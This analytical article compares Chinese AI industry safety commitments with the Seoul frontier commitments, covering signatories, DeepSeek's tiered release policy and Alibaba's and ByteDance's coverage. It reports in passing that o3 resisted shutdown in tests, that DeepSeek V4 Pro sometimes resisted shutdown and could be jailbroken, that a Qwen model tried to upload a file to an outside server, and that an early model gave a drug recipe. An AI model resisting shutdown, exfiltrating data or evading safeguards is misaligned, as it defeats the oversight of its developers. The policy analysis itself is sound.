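| Open-source releases | "Appropriate" safety measures (I) | No separate rule |
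| Data | Measures against poisoning and leaks; encryption and access controls (III) | No comparable promise |
| Infrastructure | Monitoring, simulated attacks and an emergency plan (IV) | Protection of unreleased weights (III and good practice) |
| Public information | Safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks (V) | How the company is carrying out the commitments (VII); capabilities and limitations (good practice) |
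| Research | Risks of new applications, such as agents and robots (VI) | Risks to society (good practice) |
| Published safety framework | No promise | Before the Paris summit |

The two texts are most alike on organisation, red-teaming and transparency. Singer concluded from the shared wording that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese text is more demanding in some respects. It requires companies to red-team every release and update, whereas the Seoul text lists red-teaming only among its good practices. The Chinese text also has a line on open-source releases, which is relevant because so many Chinese developers publish their weights, but each company decides what is "appropriate" and the line does not mention withholding a model.

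The Chinese text has no threshold for intolerable risk and no promise to hold back a model that exceeds one. Concordia AI also considered the Seoul text's greater emphasis on thresholds a main difference between the two texts. Outsiders could criticise a signatory for having no safety team or for releasing a model without red-teaming it, but releasing a dangerous model would not in itself break the commitments.

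Chinese companies must complete a safety assessment and register with the authorities before launching a generative AI service, which gives officials an opportunity to stop them. This may reduce the need for a promise like the one made in Seoul, since a government can be harder to ignore than a company's own published policy. But the requirement applies only to launching services, while the Seoul promise also covers developing a model, which matters if the model could cause harm inside the company or if someone could steal its weights.

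The Chinese commitments apply to AI models of every level, so signatories cannot avoid them by arguing that they have no frontier model, as Zhipu could under the Seoul text. This scope also allowed companies without a model anywhere near the frontier to sign.

### The seventeen first signatories

AGORA's English text gives the companies' legal names, some of them translated literally. A search for "DeepSeek", "MiniMax" or "ByteDance" returns no results, so it is easy to undercount the companies.

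| Legal name in the English text | Familiar name | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd. | Alibaba | E-commerce and cloud computing; Qwen models |
| Beijing Baidu Network Technology Co., Ltd. | Baidu | Search; Ernie models |
| Beijing Volcano Engine Technology Co., Ltd. | Volcano Engine (ByteDance) | Cloud computing |
| Beijing Megvii Technology Co., Ltd. | Megvii | Face and image recognition |
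| Beijing Zero One Everything Technology Co., Ltd. | 01.AI | Yi models and AI services for businesses |
| Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd. | DeepSeek | DeepSeek models |
| Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd. | Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | GLM models |
| Fourth Paradigm (Beijing) Technology Co., Ltd. | 4Paradigm | AI software for businesses |
| Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. | Huawei | Telecoms equipment, phones and chips |
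| iFlytek Co., Ltd. | iFlytek | Speech recognition and language software |
| Ant Technology Group Co., Ltd. | Ant Group | Payments and financial technology |
| 360 Security Technology Co., Ltd. | 360 | Computer security |
| Shanghai SenseTime Intelligent Technology Co., Ltd. | SenseTime | Image recognition and other AI software |
| Shanghai Xiyu Technology Co., Ltd. | MiniMax | MiniMax models and consumer AI apps |
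| Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems Co., Ltd. | Tencent | WeChat and games; Hunyuan models |
| China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology Co., Ltd. | China Telecom's AI subsidiary | AI for a state-owned telecoms operator |
| China Mobile Communications Group Co., Ltd. | China Mobile | State-owned telecoms operator |

"DeepQuest" is another translation of DeepSeek's Chinese name, 深度求索, whose last two characters can mean either "seek" or "quest". Xiyu (稀宇) is MiniMax's Chinese company name. Concordia AI's account supports both identifications, because it names DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI among the signatories and no other entries on the list could be DeepSeek or MiniMax. Volcano Engine is ByteDance's cloud business, and its signature may not cover the rest of ByteDance.

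All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list have therefore also signed the Chinese commitments. MiniMax and 01.AI both signed the Chinese commitments before the Seoul ones, which strengthens the idea that Chinese companies prefer to commit in China before they commit abroad.

Concordia AI judged that most of China's leading AI developers supported the commitments. That is fair, but the list also includes companies best known for facial recognition, payments and phone networks. Some of these also build language models, though usually not the ones people compare with the best American models. Moonshot and StepFun, which specialise in large models, were not on the list.

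### Later signatories

The AIIA called the 17 the "first companies" to sign. CAICT's 2026 report, dated January, says that 22 companies had signed by then but does not name the five newcomers.

At least one of them may have joined by the summer of 2025. According to the same report, eighteen companies disclosed that July how they were carrying out the commitments. Only seventeen had signed at first, so the eighteenth must have been either a new signatory or a company that took part without signing.

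Moonshot and StepFun could be among the five. There is no particular evidence that they are, but they are certain to be absent only from the December 2024 list. Anyone who says today that Moonshot has not signed the Chinese commitments is relying on an outdated list.

The growth of the list has attracted little attention. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, refers to voluntary commitments by seventeen Chinese companies, according to China Daily. Accounts of the Seoul list are also often out of date, but the names added to that list are public, so readers can correct the figure.

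### What the companies disclosed in July 2025

The eighteen companies disclosed 43 examples of their practices, which CAICT collected on a website. The examples cover all six commitments and include the structure of safety teams, plans for managing risk, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures.

Within seven months of the launch, the organisers had asked the companies what they were doing and published answers from most of them, which is more than most voluntary pledges produce. Assuming only signatories took part, the eighteen participants included at least thirteen of the original seventeen signatories, because only five companies signed later.

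The answers were probably not very complete, however. The eighteen companies gave forty-three examples, an average of about 2.4 each, while one example for every commitment would have meant six per company. Some examples may cover several commitments, but it seems unlikely that many companies accounted for all six separately.

It is also unclear how thoroughly anyone checked the examples. CAICT's report mentions testing as a possible future step for the industry, to ensure that companies' disclosures are true and have a practical effect. In the report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, all signatories of the commitments, for their guidance and support. CAICT knows the companies well and can get answers from them, but it is not an independent auditor.

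### The July 2025 framework

A second version of the commitments, with a new sponsor, appeared that same month. On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yu Xiaohui presented the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another research body under the industry ministry. They presented it at a session on AI development and safety hosted by CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

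CnAISDA is an unusual sponsor for a company pledge because none of its founders were companies. Concordia AI lists eight founding members: three universities and research institutes, three state-backed laboratories and two think tanks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main function was to represent China in international discussions of AI. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not seem to be set up to test models itself, although some of its members test models. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

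This helps to explain why CAICT revised the text so soon. Chinese companies had made the original pledge to a Chinese industry body. CnAISDA could show the revised version to foreign guests, and CAICT published it in Chinese and English together. CAICT also reported that international participants had praised the companies' voluntary commitments.

The 2025 revision leaves the first five commitments almost unchanged, so the framework still has baselines in place of thresholds and still lacks a promise not to deploy. In the new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, companies promise to take part in global discussions of AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They also promise to educate the public and provide training, to narrow the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who don't.

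In Commitment VI, companies now promise to assess how people could misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent its misuse in "high-risk scenarios". The text does not specify the fields or scenarios. Biological weapons and cyberattacks would be natural candidates, but a company could choose something much less serious and still claim to have kept the promise.

CAICT's announcement mentions only additions, but the 2025 revision also removed Commitment VI's references to bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied AI, and they appear nowhere else in the new version. The commitments therefore became less explicit about AI systems that people cannot control, even as they became more explicit about misuse.

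The organisers still seem interested in the risk of losing control of AI. CAICT's report of January 2026 discusses it at some length and describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests. Perhaps the drafters thought that the broader phrase "frontier safety" already covered this risk, or simply wanted a shorter text. Either way, a company that ignores the risk of losing control of its agents would now be harder to criticise under the commitments. Elmgren and colleagues describe the framework as slightly expanded, with marginally more emphasis on cooperation and frontier risks. They are right about the additions but miss this omission.

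### Whether DeepSeek stayed away

Elmgren and colleagues also wrote that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from what they called the second round of commitments. DeepSeek had become the most famous AI company in China since signing the first version, and its absence, if true, could mean that it was losing interest in such promises.

A reader objected in a comment under the article that there had been no second round to miss, because the framework was only the AIIA's plan for future work and companies had not yet signed it. The reader added that DeepSeek and other major companies had disclosed that same month how they were carrying out the original commitments, and linked to CAICT's website as evidence.

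CAICT's announcement gives some support to the view that no companies signed the framework the day it was presented. It names four organisations that presented the framework, none of them a company, and has no list of signatories. According to the framework's opening, the members of CnAISDA launched it. CAICT's 2026 report also gives some support to this view, because it gives the number of companies that had signed the December 2024 commitments but no such figure for the framework. If no companies signed that day, DeepSeek's absence does not set it apart from Alibaba or Tencent.

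The framework consists of seven commitments in the first person plural, which "we" will treat as a code of conduct, rather than a work plan. The announcement separately describes future work, in which CAICT would put the framework into practice with "signatory companies" through disclosures and testing. This phrase could refer to the companies that signed in December 2024 or to a new group that signed the framework. Elmgren and colleagues may have known who was in any new group, but their article does not name any company that took part.

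The claim about DeepSeek's disclosure is plausible, because if at least thirteen of the original seventeen signatories took part in July 2025, DeepSeek was probably one of them. CAICT's report confirms that the disclosures took place, but it does not name the eighteen companies, so it does not confirm that DeepSeek contributed. Any disclosure by DeepSeek would also have concerned the first version of the commitments, so it would not show what DeepSeek thought of the second.

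On balance, the reader's argument about the alleged absence was stronger. There is no published list of companies for the framework, so no company can be conspicuously absent from one. DeepSeek's December 2024 signature still stands, and nothing that happened in Shanghai shows that the company wanted to withdraw it.

### The Shanghai conference of July 2026

The following year's conference, held from 17 to 20 July 2026, would have been an obvious occasion for a third version. The chair's statement, which 凤凰网's *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明（全文）* (2026) reproduces, calls on leading AI companies to develop AI prudently, give large models the necessary guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. It also calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and do, and for AI to remain under human control at all times.

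The statement, a set of conference recommendations rather than company promises, goes further in some ways than the commitments of 2024 and 2025. It names the danger that frontier AI poses to power, finance, communications and transport, and it restores the concern about control that the 2025 framework had dropped.

At the conference, CnAISDA held a closed-door discussion of frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure on 18 July, covering evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The next day, more than twenty experts and policymakers met there for a forum on frontier AI and agent safety. According to the headline of CRI's *AI 안전 거버넌스 성과 상하이서 집중 발표* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster's Korean service, results in AI safety governance were presented in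 Shanghai.

On the same day, Concordia AI launched a new version of its risk monitoring platform. The following month, it reported in an update listed in its *AI Safety in China* that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had set this threshold itself, because the Chinese commitments still did not require companies to set one. None of these events seems to have produced a new company pledge, so the July 2025 framework is the latest known version.

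## DeepSeek: signed in China, not in Seoul

By June 2026, DeepSeek had signed the Chinese commitments but not the Seoul ones, so it had never promised to publish a safety framework. It still published one on 3 December 2026. The framework sets conditions for releasing the company's most capable models and meets much, but not all, of the Seoul commitments.

### From Seoul to Paris

DeepSeek was founded in Hangzhou in July 2023, according to a profile by the research firm Exovera (2025). It was ten months old when the Seoul summit opened, so its absence from the first sixteen signatories is not surprising. The company on the Chinese list is in Beijing and, apart from the city, has almost the same name, which may be why some news reports place DeepSeek in Hangzhou and others in Beijing.

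DeepSeek was still little known when it signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024. It became prominent the next month, when it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that Singer ranked among the best open models in the world. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report. DeepSeek's safety record also drew new attention. An earlier, weaker model had been easy to jailbreak, or prompt into bypassing its safeguards, and had reportedly given a user a recipe for methamphetamine.

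Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul list at the Paris summit in February. MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the summit, but DeepSeek did not. It was no longer obscure, but it had released R1 less than three weeks earlier, and a small company suddenly in demand may have had other priorities. It has had plenty of time to sign since then, but in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute still listed it as "Not Signed".

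DeepSeek said little in public about severe risks that year. In September DIGITIMES, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the company had quietly evaluated its systems for frontier risks. The scope and timing were unknown, and DeepSeek did not comment. Experts attributed such discretion to the Chinese authorities' alertness to AI risks, which made companies wary of damaging market confidence. If they were right, a Chinese company's silence was weak evidence of what it did internally, and DeepSeek's alleged absence from the July 2025 framework was even weaker evidence because the absence itself was doubtful.

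Even so, a reader who inferred from the Seoul list in 2025 that DeepSeek had no published safety framework would have been right. The Institute looked for one that autumn and found none.

### Four areas of risk

The December 2026 document is a 12-page public summary of DeepSeek's internal rules, which the company posted in the "transparency centre" of its website. The most detailed account, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), lists four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

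In the first two areas, the main worry is that AI lets people carry out attacks they previously lacked the skill for, such as by helping them design a weapon. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change what people believe or do on a large scale. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek's loss-of-control category includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, resist changes to their goals, seek power, or build other AI systems on their own. This list is much more specific than either version of the Chinese commitments.

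Before each release, DeepSeek tests the model in all four areas and tries to determine what it can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. As 刘 explains, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to do so. The distinction is sensible, but it helps more with loss of control than with misuse. A model with no inclination to attack a computer network can still be dangerous if it follows instructions from someone who wants to.

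### Two channels, two approvals

DeepSeek offers its models as a service, through its website and an API, and as downloadable weights. The policy requires one approval for offering a model as a service and another for releasing its weights.

The two channels have different safeguards. DeepSeek trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training remains in the released weights, although skilled users may be able to undo it. The filters on a model's inputs and outputs stay on DeepSeek's servers, so the company switches them off and tests the model again in all four areas before releasing any weights. A model might pass the first test because the filters caught nearly every dangerous request, then fail once they are off.

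The policy's other measures for open releases are weaker. DeepSeek will watch for public reports of problems and accept complaints, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. It also says that its licences and terms of use will cover the harms in the four areas. This is hard to reconcile with the MIT licence, under which it releases most of its weights, because the standard version allows use for any purpose. Unless DeepSeek adds terms to the licence, this safeguard will have little effect on downloaded models.

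### The three tiers

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest downloadable models and with the leading closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services. It makes a separate comparison in each area of risk and ignores the model's overall ranking.

| Tier | Ability in one area of risk | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
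| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; testing without external filters, and consideration of a phased release; the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; the ethics committee's approval |

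A red-line analysis estimates how much risk would remain after safeguards and how far that is from a level DeepSeek will not accept, a distance called the safety margin. An L3 model's weights are presumed to stay private unless the analysis justifies an exception.

The red lines draw partly on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI first published in July 2025. DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of that framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). So DeepSeek has adopted the central idea of the Seoul commitments without signing them, and its reference is a Chinese document, which fits the preference for Chinese roots that Singer describes.

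The AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. The policy also separates the teams that test models from the teams that manage releases. This should make it harder for a product manager to soften an unfavorable test result, but the final decision on open weights still belongs to a committee of insiders, some of whom will have commercial reasons to want a release.

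### One model's path through the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has built a model called Heron. Its testers score Heron's dangerous abilities from 0 to 100 and compare the scores with the best in the two reference groups. The numbers are invented, and the real policy relies on experts' judgement rather than a single score.

| Area of risk | Heron | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Heron's tier |
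|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 62 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 40 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 58 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 45 | 65 | L1 |

Heron is weaker on average than the best open-weight models, but it is unusually good at hacking. A policy based on overall rankings would treat it as an ordinary release.

DeepSeek first tests Heron with its filters on. The filters stop almost all requests for help with an attack, so the company puts Heron online. It then switches the filters off, and Heron helps with a third of the same requests. Because Heron is in L2 for cyberattacks, DeepSeek does a red-line analysis. It retrains the model to refuse more of these requests, since that protection is part of the weights, and considers giving the weights to a small group of security researchers first. The committee approves, and DeepSeek publishes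 the weights.

The next version, Heron 2, scores 82 for cyberattacks, higher than the best closed model, so it is in L3. Suppose the red line is a model that enables someone with no training to shut down a power grid. If Heron 2 consistently fails at several of the necessary steps, DeepSeek can record a safety margin and release the weights. If it comes close to succeeding, DeepSeek keeps the weights private. According to the news site 凤凰网, DeepSeek's options when it judges the remaining risk unacceptable include pausing the release, substituting another version of the model and removing the dangerous ability. DeepSeek could still offer Heron 2 online if the filters worked well enough there.

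A year later, another company publishes the weights of a model that scores 90. Heron 2 has not changed, but it is now in L1 for cyberattacks, and DeepSeek can release it after an ordinary assessment.

Once anyone can download a model that scores 90, keeping one that scores 82 private protects very little. DeepSeek's risk estimates therefore include a model's marginal contribution, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. They also include the severity and likelihood of each harm, how uncertain the estimate is, and the model's cumulative contribution, which presumably means the combined effect of many releases.

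But the argument also makes DeepSeek's caution depend on that of other companies. If a less careful company releases a dangerous model, the ceiling of L1 rises for DeepSeek, and any company with a similar policy could follow. If Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest downloadable model in an area, then Moonshot, which has no known commitment of this kind, sets the level below which DeepSeek needs no red-line analysis.

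The upper boundary, where L3 begins, also rises as American companies improve their closed models. If Chinese models remain some months behind, DeepSeek's will seldom reach L3, which carries its strictest rule. The L2 conditions therefore matter more in practice, although the L3 rule has attracted more attention.

### Compared with the Seoul commitments

**Thresholds.** Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and DeepSeek only partly meets this standard. Its tiers are clear enough that outsiders could roughly check them against public test results, but they only determine how closely DeepSeek examines a model. The limits are the red lines, and for these DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers. The Seoul text does not require numbers, and they would be hard to justify for something like manipulation. But without them,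 two competent experts could look at the same results and disagree about whether any margin is left.

DeepSeek says it will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. This matches the Seoul promise not to deploy such a model, and DeepSeek's special rule for open weights goes further than the Seoul text. But the Seoul signatories also promised not to *develop* such a model. Published accounts of DeepSeek's policy describe ways to stop or change a release but no promise to stop training. This difference matters for dangers that arise before release, although DeepSeek does promise to protect its weights against theft. American companies were already discussing the stage before release. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, as 刘 reports.

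**Publication.** DeepSeek has published a framework, and a Seoul signatory that did the same on time would have met the requirement. DeepSeek also promises to release every general-purpose model with a model card, a short document that will confirm the model was assessed under the policy, summarise the test results and give the reasons for release. This may be the most useful promise in the document, because DeepSeek had published so little before. But DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. Readers will learn that DeepSeek found a margin, and perhaps why, but may be unable to check how large it was. The Seoul text allows companies to withhold sensitive details, so this is a weakness but not a clear failure to comply.

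On outside scrutiny, DeepSeek does about as much as the Seoul text asks, since its model cards will include summaries of external evaluations. In late November 2026, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, examined the August version of V4 Pro. DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings. According to Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa para saber si su V4 Pro escapa* (2026), the evaluation found that the August version was substantially safer than the April version and had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers. It also found that the model sometimes resisted being shut down and that skilled users could get around its safeguards.

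DeepSeek's willingness to pay for a report it could not edit counts in its favour. But it chose the evaluator, Concordia AI, which also helped write the framework from which the policy takes its red-line categories. An evaluator that had not helped write the framework would be more likely to notice a risk it leaves out.

### What the Seoul list misses

By December 2026, DeepSeek was doing much of what the Seoul signatories committed to, though it had not joined them as of the list's only known update. It had named the severe risks it tests for, promised not to release a model whose risk it finds unacceptable, made particular people responsible, and published the resulting framework. Zhipu, which signed in Seoul on the first day, still had no published framework in June 2026, so the list is now probably a misleading guide to which of the two has one.

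Signing would not have made DeepSeek's policy much easier to enforce either, since the Seoul commitments have no penalties. 刘 doubts whether any AI company will keep to its own safety rules when they conflict with its commercial interests, and DeepSeek has a strong interest in openness. In the policy, DeepSeek reaffirms that it will keep releasing weights, arguing that this speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect its models and helps defenders protect their systems. DeepSeek's next-generation model, V5, may be the first major test of the policy. If V5 reaches L2 or L3 in any area, the company will have to decide whether to delay or withhold the kind of open-weight release that made it famous, and its model card should show how it reached that decision.

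## Alibaba and ByteDance: which part of a company signed

DeepSeek does little besides train models, so it hardly matters which of its companies signed the Chinese commitments. It matters more for Alibaba and ByteDance, which have many subsidiaries. Alibaba signed through Alibaba (China) Co., and ByteDance's only signatory is Volcano Engine, its cloud business. Neither group is on the Seoul list. Alibaba's signature probably covers the team that trains the Qwen models, although Alibaba does not seem to have confirmed this publicly. It is less clear what ByteDance's signature covers.

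### The unit that trains Qwen

Sources name Qwen's developer differently. The World Internet Conference (2025), a Chinese-led international organisation, credited Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba credits only "Alibaba" on its website. The Future of Life Institute grades the developer under the name Alibaba Cloud.

"Alibaba Cloud" was a reasonable label in 2025, but Alibaba has since reorganised its AI business three times. The Qwen models came from Tongyi Lab. The lab's head, Zhou Jingren, was also Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026). On 16 March 2026, Alibaba moved the lab and four other units into a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, runs the new group directly, Reuters reported. Lin Junyang, the head of the Qwen model division, had left earlier that month.

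On 8 April, Alibaba turned Tongyi Lab into a full business unit, still under Zhou. It made Li Feifei responsible for Alibaba Cloud's technology, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026). On 8 June, it created Token Foundry, as Chen reported in *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (2026). The new unit combined the Tongyi unit with a laboratory that had built a video generator and a world model, which simulates an environment.

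Token Foundry therefore trains Qwen today. Token Hub also has a separate unit named after Qwen, which is easy to mistake for the model's developer but appears to run the consumer app. DoNews' *成立Token Foundry事业部，阿里大模型加速冲刺SOTA* (2026) places the two units side by side in the organisation and lists the Qwen base models among Token Foundry's products.

### Whether the signature covers Qwen

The commitments have no legal force, so which part of Alibaba signed matters mainly for whose work the promises cover. In the first commitment of the China AI Industry Alliance text, signatories promise to set up specialised teams "within the enterprise" to assess risks. The text does not define "enterprise", which could mean the company that signed or the whole group.

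The wider meaning seems more likely because Qwen is Alibaba's main family of AI models, and an AI safety promise that excluded it would mean little. CAICT, which collects information from signatories, also referred to Alibaba as a whole when describing the company's safety requirements for its products. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with a two-layer safety strategy, with one layer run by the Qwen team and the other by Alibaba's security team. If the index is right, responsibility for Qwen's safety is already shared between units. Since March, Qwen's developers have worked in a business group under Alibaba's chief executive.

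The Chinese list does not follow a consistent rule about which company in a group should sign. China Mobile's group company signed, while China Telecom signed through its AI subsidiary, so a subsidiary's signature can't automatically count as a promise by its parent. Alibaba's parent, Alibaba Group Holding, is not on the list. This may simply be because it is registered in the Cayman Islands and a Chinese industry body would naturally deal with a company in mainland China.

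It is reasonable to record Alibaba as a signatory and assume that its commitments cover Qwen, as long as the record labels this as an assumption. A statement from Alibaba would settle whether they do, as would a disclosure to CAICT describing how Alibaba tests Qwen under the commitments.

Signing as a legal company has one advantage over signing as a laboratory. Neither Token Hub nor Token Foundry existed in December 2024, so if Tongyi Lab had signed in its own name, it would now be unclear whether Token Foundry had inherited the commitment.

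### What Alibaba has published about severe risks

Alibaba had no published safety framework by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, and there is no sign that it has published one since. The Institute's experts gave it a D− for safety frameworks, up from an F in 2025, and an F for risk assessment. Alibaba's overall grade was also a D−, and its score was almost identical to Zhipu's. The Institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users want.

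Alibaba's web page *Model Governance* is the closest thing to a framework. It lists six principles, including "Safety and Reliability" and "Trustworthiness and Controllability", and says that Alibaba applies them from a model's design to its use. Most of the detail concerns what customers may do. For example, they may not use Qwen to commit fraud, exploit children or promote terrorism, and they must have a qualified professional review high-risk decisions in medicine, law and finance.

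These sensible rules cover when customers may lose access to a model, but not when Alibaba would hold one back. The page sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and its list of prohibited uses does not mention chemical or biological weapons. Its warning against interfering with power grids and other critical systems is also a rule for users.

Alibaba can enforce its rules by issuing warnings, limiting accounts or ending a customer's access, but these measures don't affect people who run downloaded weights outside its service. The page does not name the unit responsible for enforcement, and at one point it assigns the task to "the Qwen model", presumably meaning the people at Alibaba who run it.

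Alibaba also reports, on its page *Business integrity*, that Qwen was among the first models to receive enhanced-level certification under China's national standard for generative AI safety. This certification does not establish what level of severe risk Alibaba itself would refuse to accept.

Alibaba has published more information about some of its models than others. When it launched Qwen3.8-Max in the summer of 2026, it offered the weights for download under a custom licence but had not yet published a technical report or model card, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. This did not necessarily break the Chinese commitments, which let companies describe a model's risks in service agreements or other documents.

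The launch of Qwen4-Max on 16 November revealed more. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba kept training data that helps the model find and fix software flaws but removed data intended to improve its attack skills. The company also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These measures address some of the same dangers as DeepSeek's policy and the Seoul signatories' frameworks.

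It is hard to judge how well they work. Finding a flaw is often the first step in exploiting it, so a model trained for defence may still learn much of what an attacker needs. A framework would explain how Alibaba tests for this and what result would stop a release. This matters in practice because Qwen4-Max is a strong model. It scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, a coding test, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5, well behind Opus 5.5 at 59.6.

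Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max's weights private. This makes misuse easier to control, but the decision may have been commercial, since Alibaba sells access to the model. Without a published policy, outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba would keep the next model's weights private, for safety or any other reason.

Other companies have raised concerns about earlier Qwen models. In October, the Canadian developer Cohere said that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so it has an interest in making the allegation, but the allegation is specific and serious. Under DeepSeek's policy, a tendency to do this would be relevant to the loss-of-control assessment. Alibaba has no comparable public policy.

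### Why an investment is not a signature

Alibaba has invested in several other developers, including Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot. Zhipu and MiniMax signed both sets of commitments, while Moonshot is on neither the Seoul list nor the first Chinese one. Alibaba's backing is therefore very weak evidence of whether a company has signed.

When the Seoul commitments were announced, The Hindu named Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi as backers of Zhipu, which had signed. None of the four made the commitments themselves, though all of them now build their own language models. If a signature also covered a company's investors, Zhipu's would have added all four to the Seoul list.

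A shareholder's influence is different from a promise by the people who decide whether to train and release a model. As an investor, Alibaba could encourage Moonshot to publish a safety framework, especially if it has a large stake or a board seat. Moonshot also competes with Qwen, which is a good reason not to treat the two as one developer.

Ant Group, which runs the Alipay payment service, began as part of Alibaba, and Alibaba is still a large minority shareholder. Ant signed the Chinese commitments separately, under its own legal name. It also trains its own language models, called Ling, so its signature covers work that Alibaba's does not.

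Ant signed separately, which is mild evidence that the organisers did not expect Alibaba's signature to cover its affiliates. It is weaker evidence about whether that signature covers Qwen, because Alibaba develops Qwen inside the group.

### ByteDance and Volcano Engine

A research team called Seed trains ByteDance's models, including the Doubao language models and the Seedance video generator. Volcano Engine sells businesses access to these models, along with computing power and other cloud services.

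Volcano Engine could keep many of the promises by itself. It can encrypt customers' data, monitor its servers, prepare for security incidents and explain a model's limitations in its service agreements. It can also red-team a Doubao model before offering it to customers. Since businesses buy ByteDance's models through Volcano Engine, these measures could protect many people.

In the Chinese text, companies also promise to protect training data from tampering and to manage risks throughout development. Volcano Engine cannot keep these promises for Doubao unless Seed cooperates.

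Suppose Seed finishes a model that is unusually good at planning cyberattacks. Volcano Engine discovers this in testing and refuses to sell access. Volcano Engine, the signatory, has then kept its promise, but ByteDance could still put the model in its own consumer app or publish the weights. Either step would break the commitments only if Volcano Engine signed for the whole group rather than just for itself.

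As with Alibaba, the signature may cover the whole group. Volcano Engine deals with businesses and may have been the part of ByteDance that worked with the AI Industry Alliance, and ByteDance may have asked it to sign for the whole group. But the argument is weaker than it is for Alibaba, because the signatory's name refers to one line of business and doesn't include the group's best-known name. The Future of Life Institute does not grade ByteDance, so its index doesn't help settle the question.

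Volcano Engine, a ByteDance company, made the Chinese commitments in December 2024, and ByteDance had not joined the Seoul list by its last known update. We cannot conclude from this that Seed has promised to red-team every model, or that ByteDance's management has accepted responsibility for the commitments across the group. We also cannot conclude that ByteDance refused to commit Seed, because nothing is known about why Volcano Engine was the company that signed.

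### Google's entry and what a careful list would record

The Seoul list mostly uses familiar names. Google signed as Google, together with Google DeepMind, its laboratory that trains the Gemini models. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, but it is still clear from the entry that the promises apply to Gemini.

The Chinese list is more precise about which legal company signed, but this can make it harder to tell which models the promises cover. Replacing every legal name with a familiar one would make the list easier to read and companies such as ByteDance easier to find, but it would also hide the uncertainty about ByteDance.

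A careful list-maker should therefore record the signing entity, the group and the unit that trains the models as separate facts:

| List | Signing entity | Group | Unit that trains the models | Does the signature cover that unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Alibaba (China) Co. | Alibaba | Token Foundry since June 2026; previously Tongyi Lab | Probably |
| Chinese | Ant Technology Group Co. | Ant, an Alibaba affiliate | Ant's own AI teams | Yes, for Ant's models only |
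| Chinese | Beijing Volcano Engine Technology Co. | ByteDance | Seed | Unclear |
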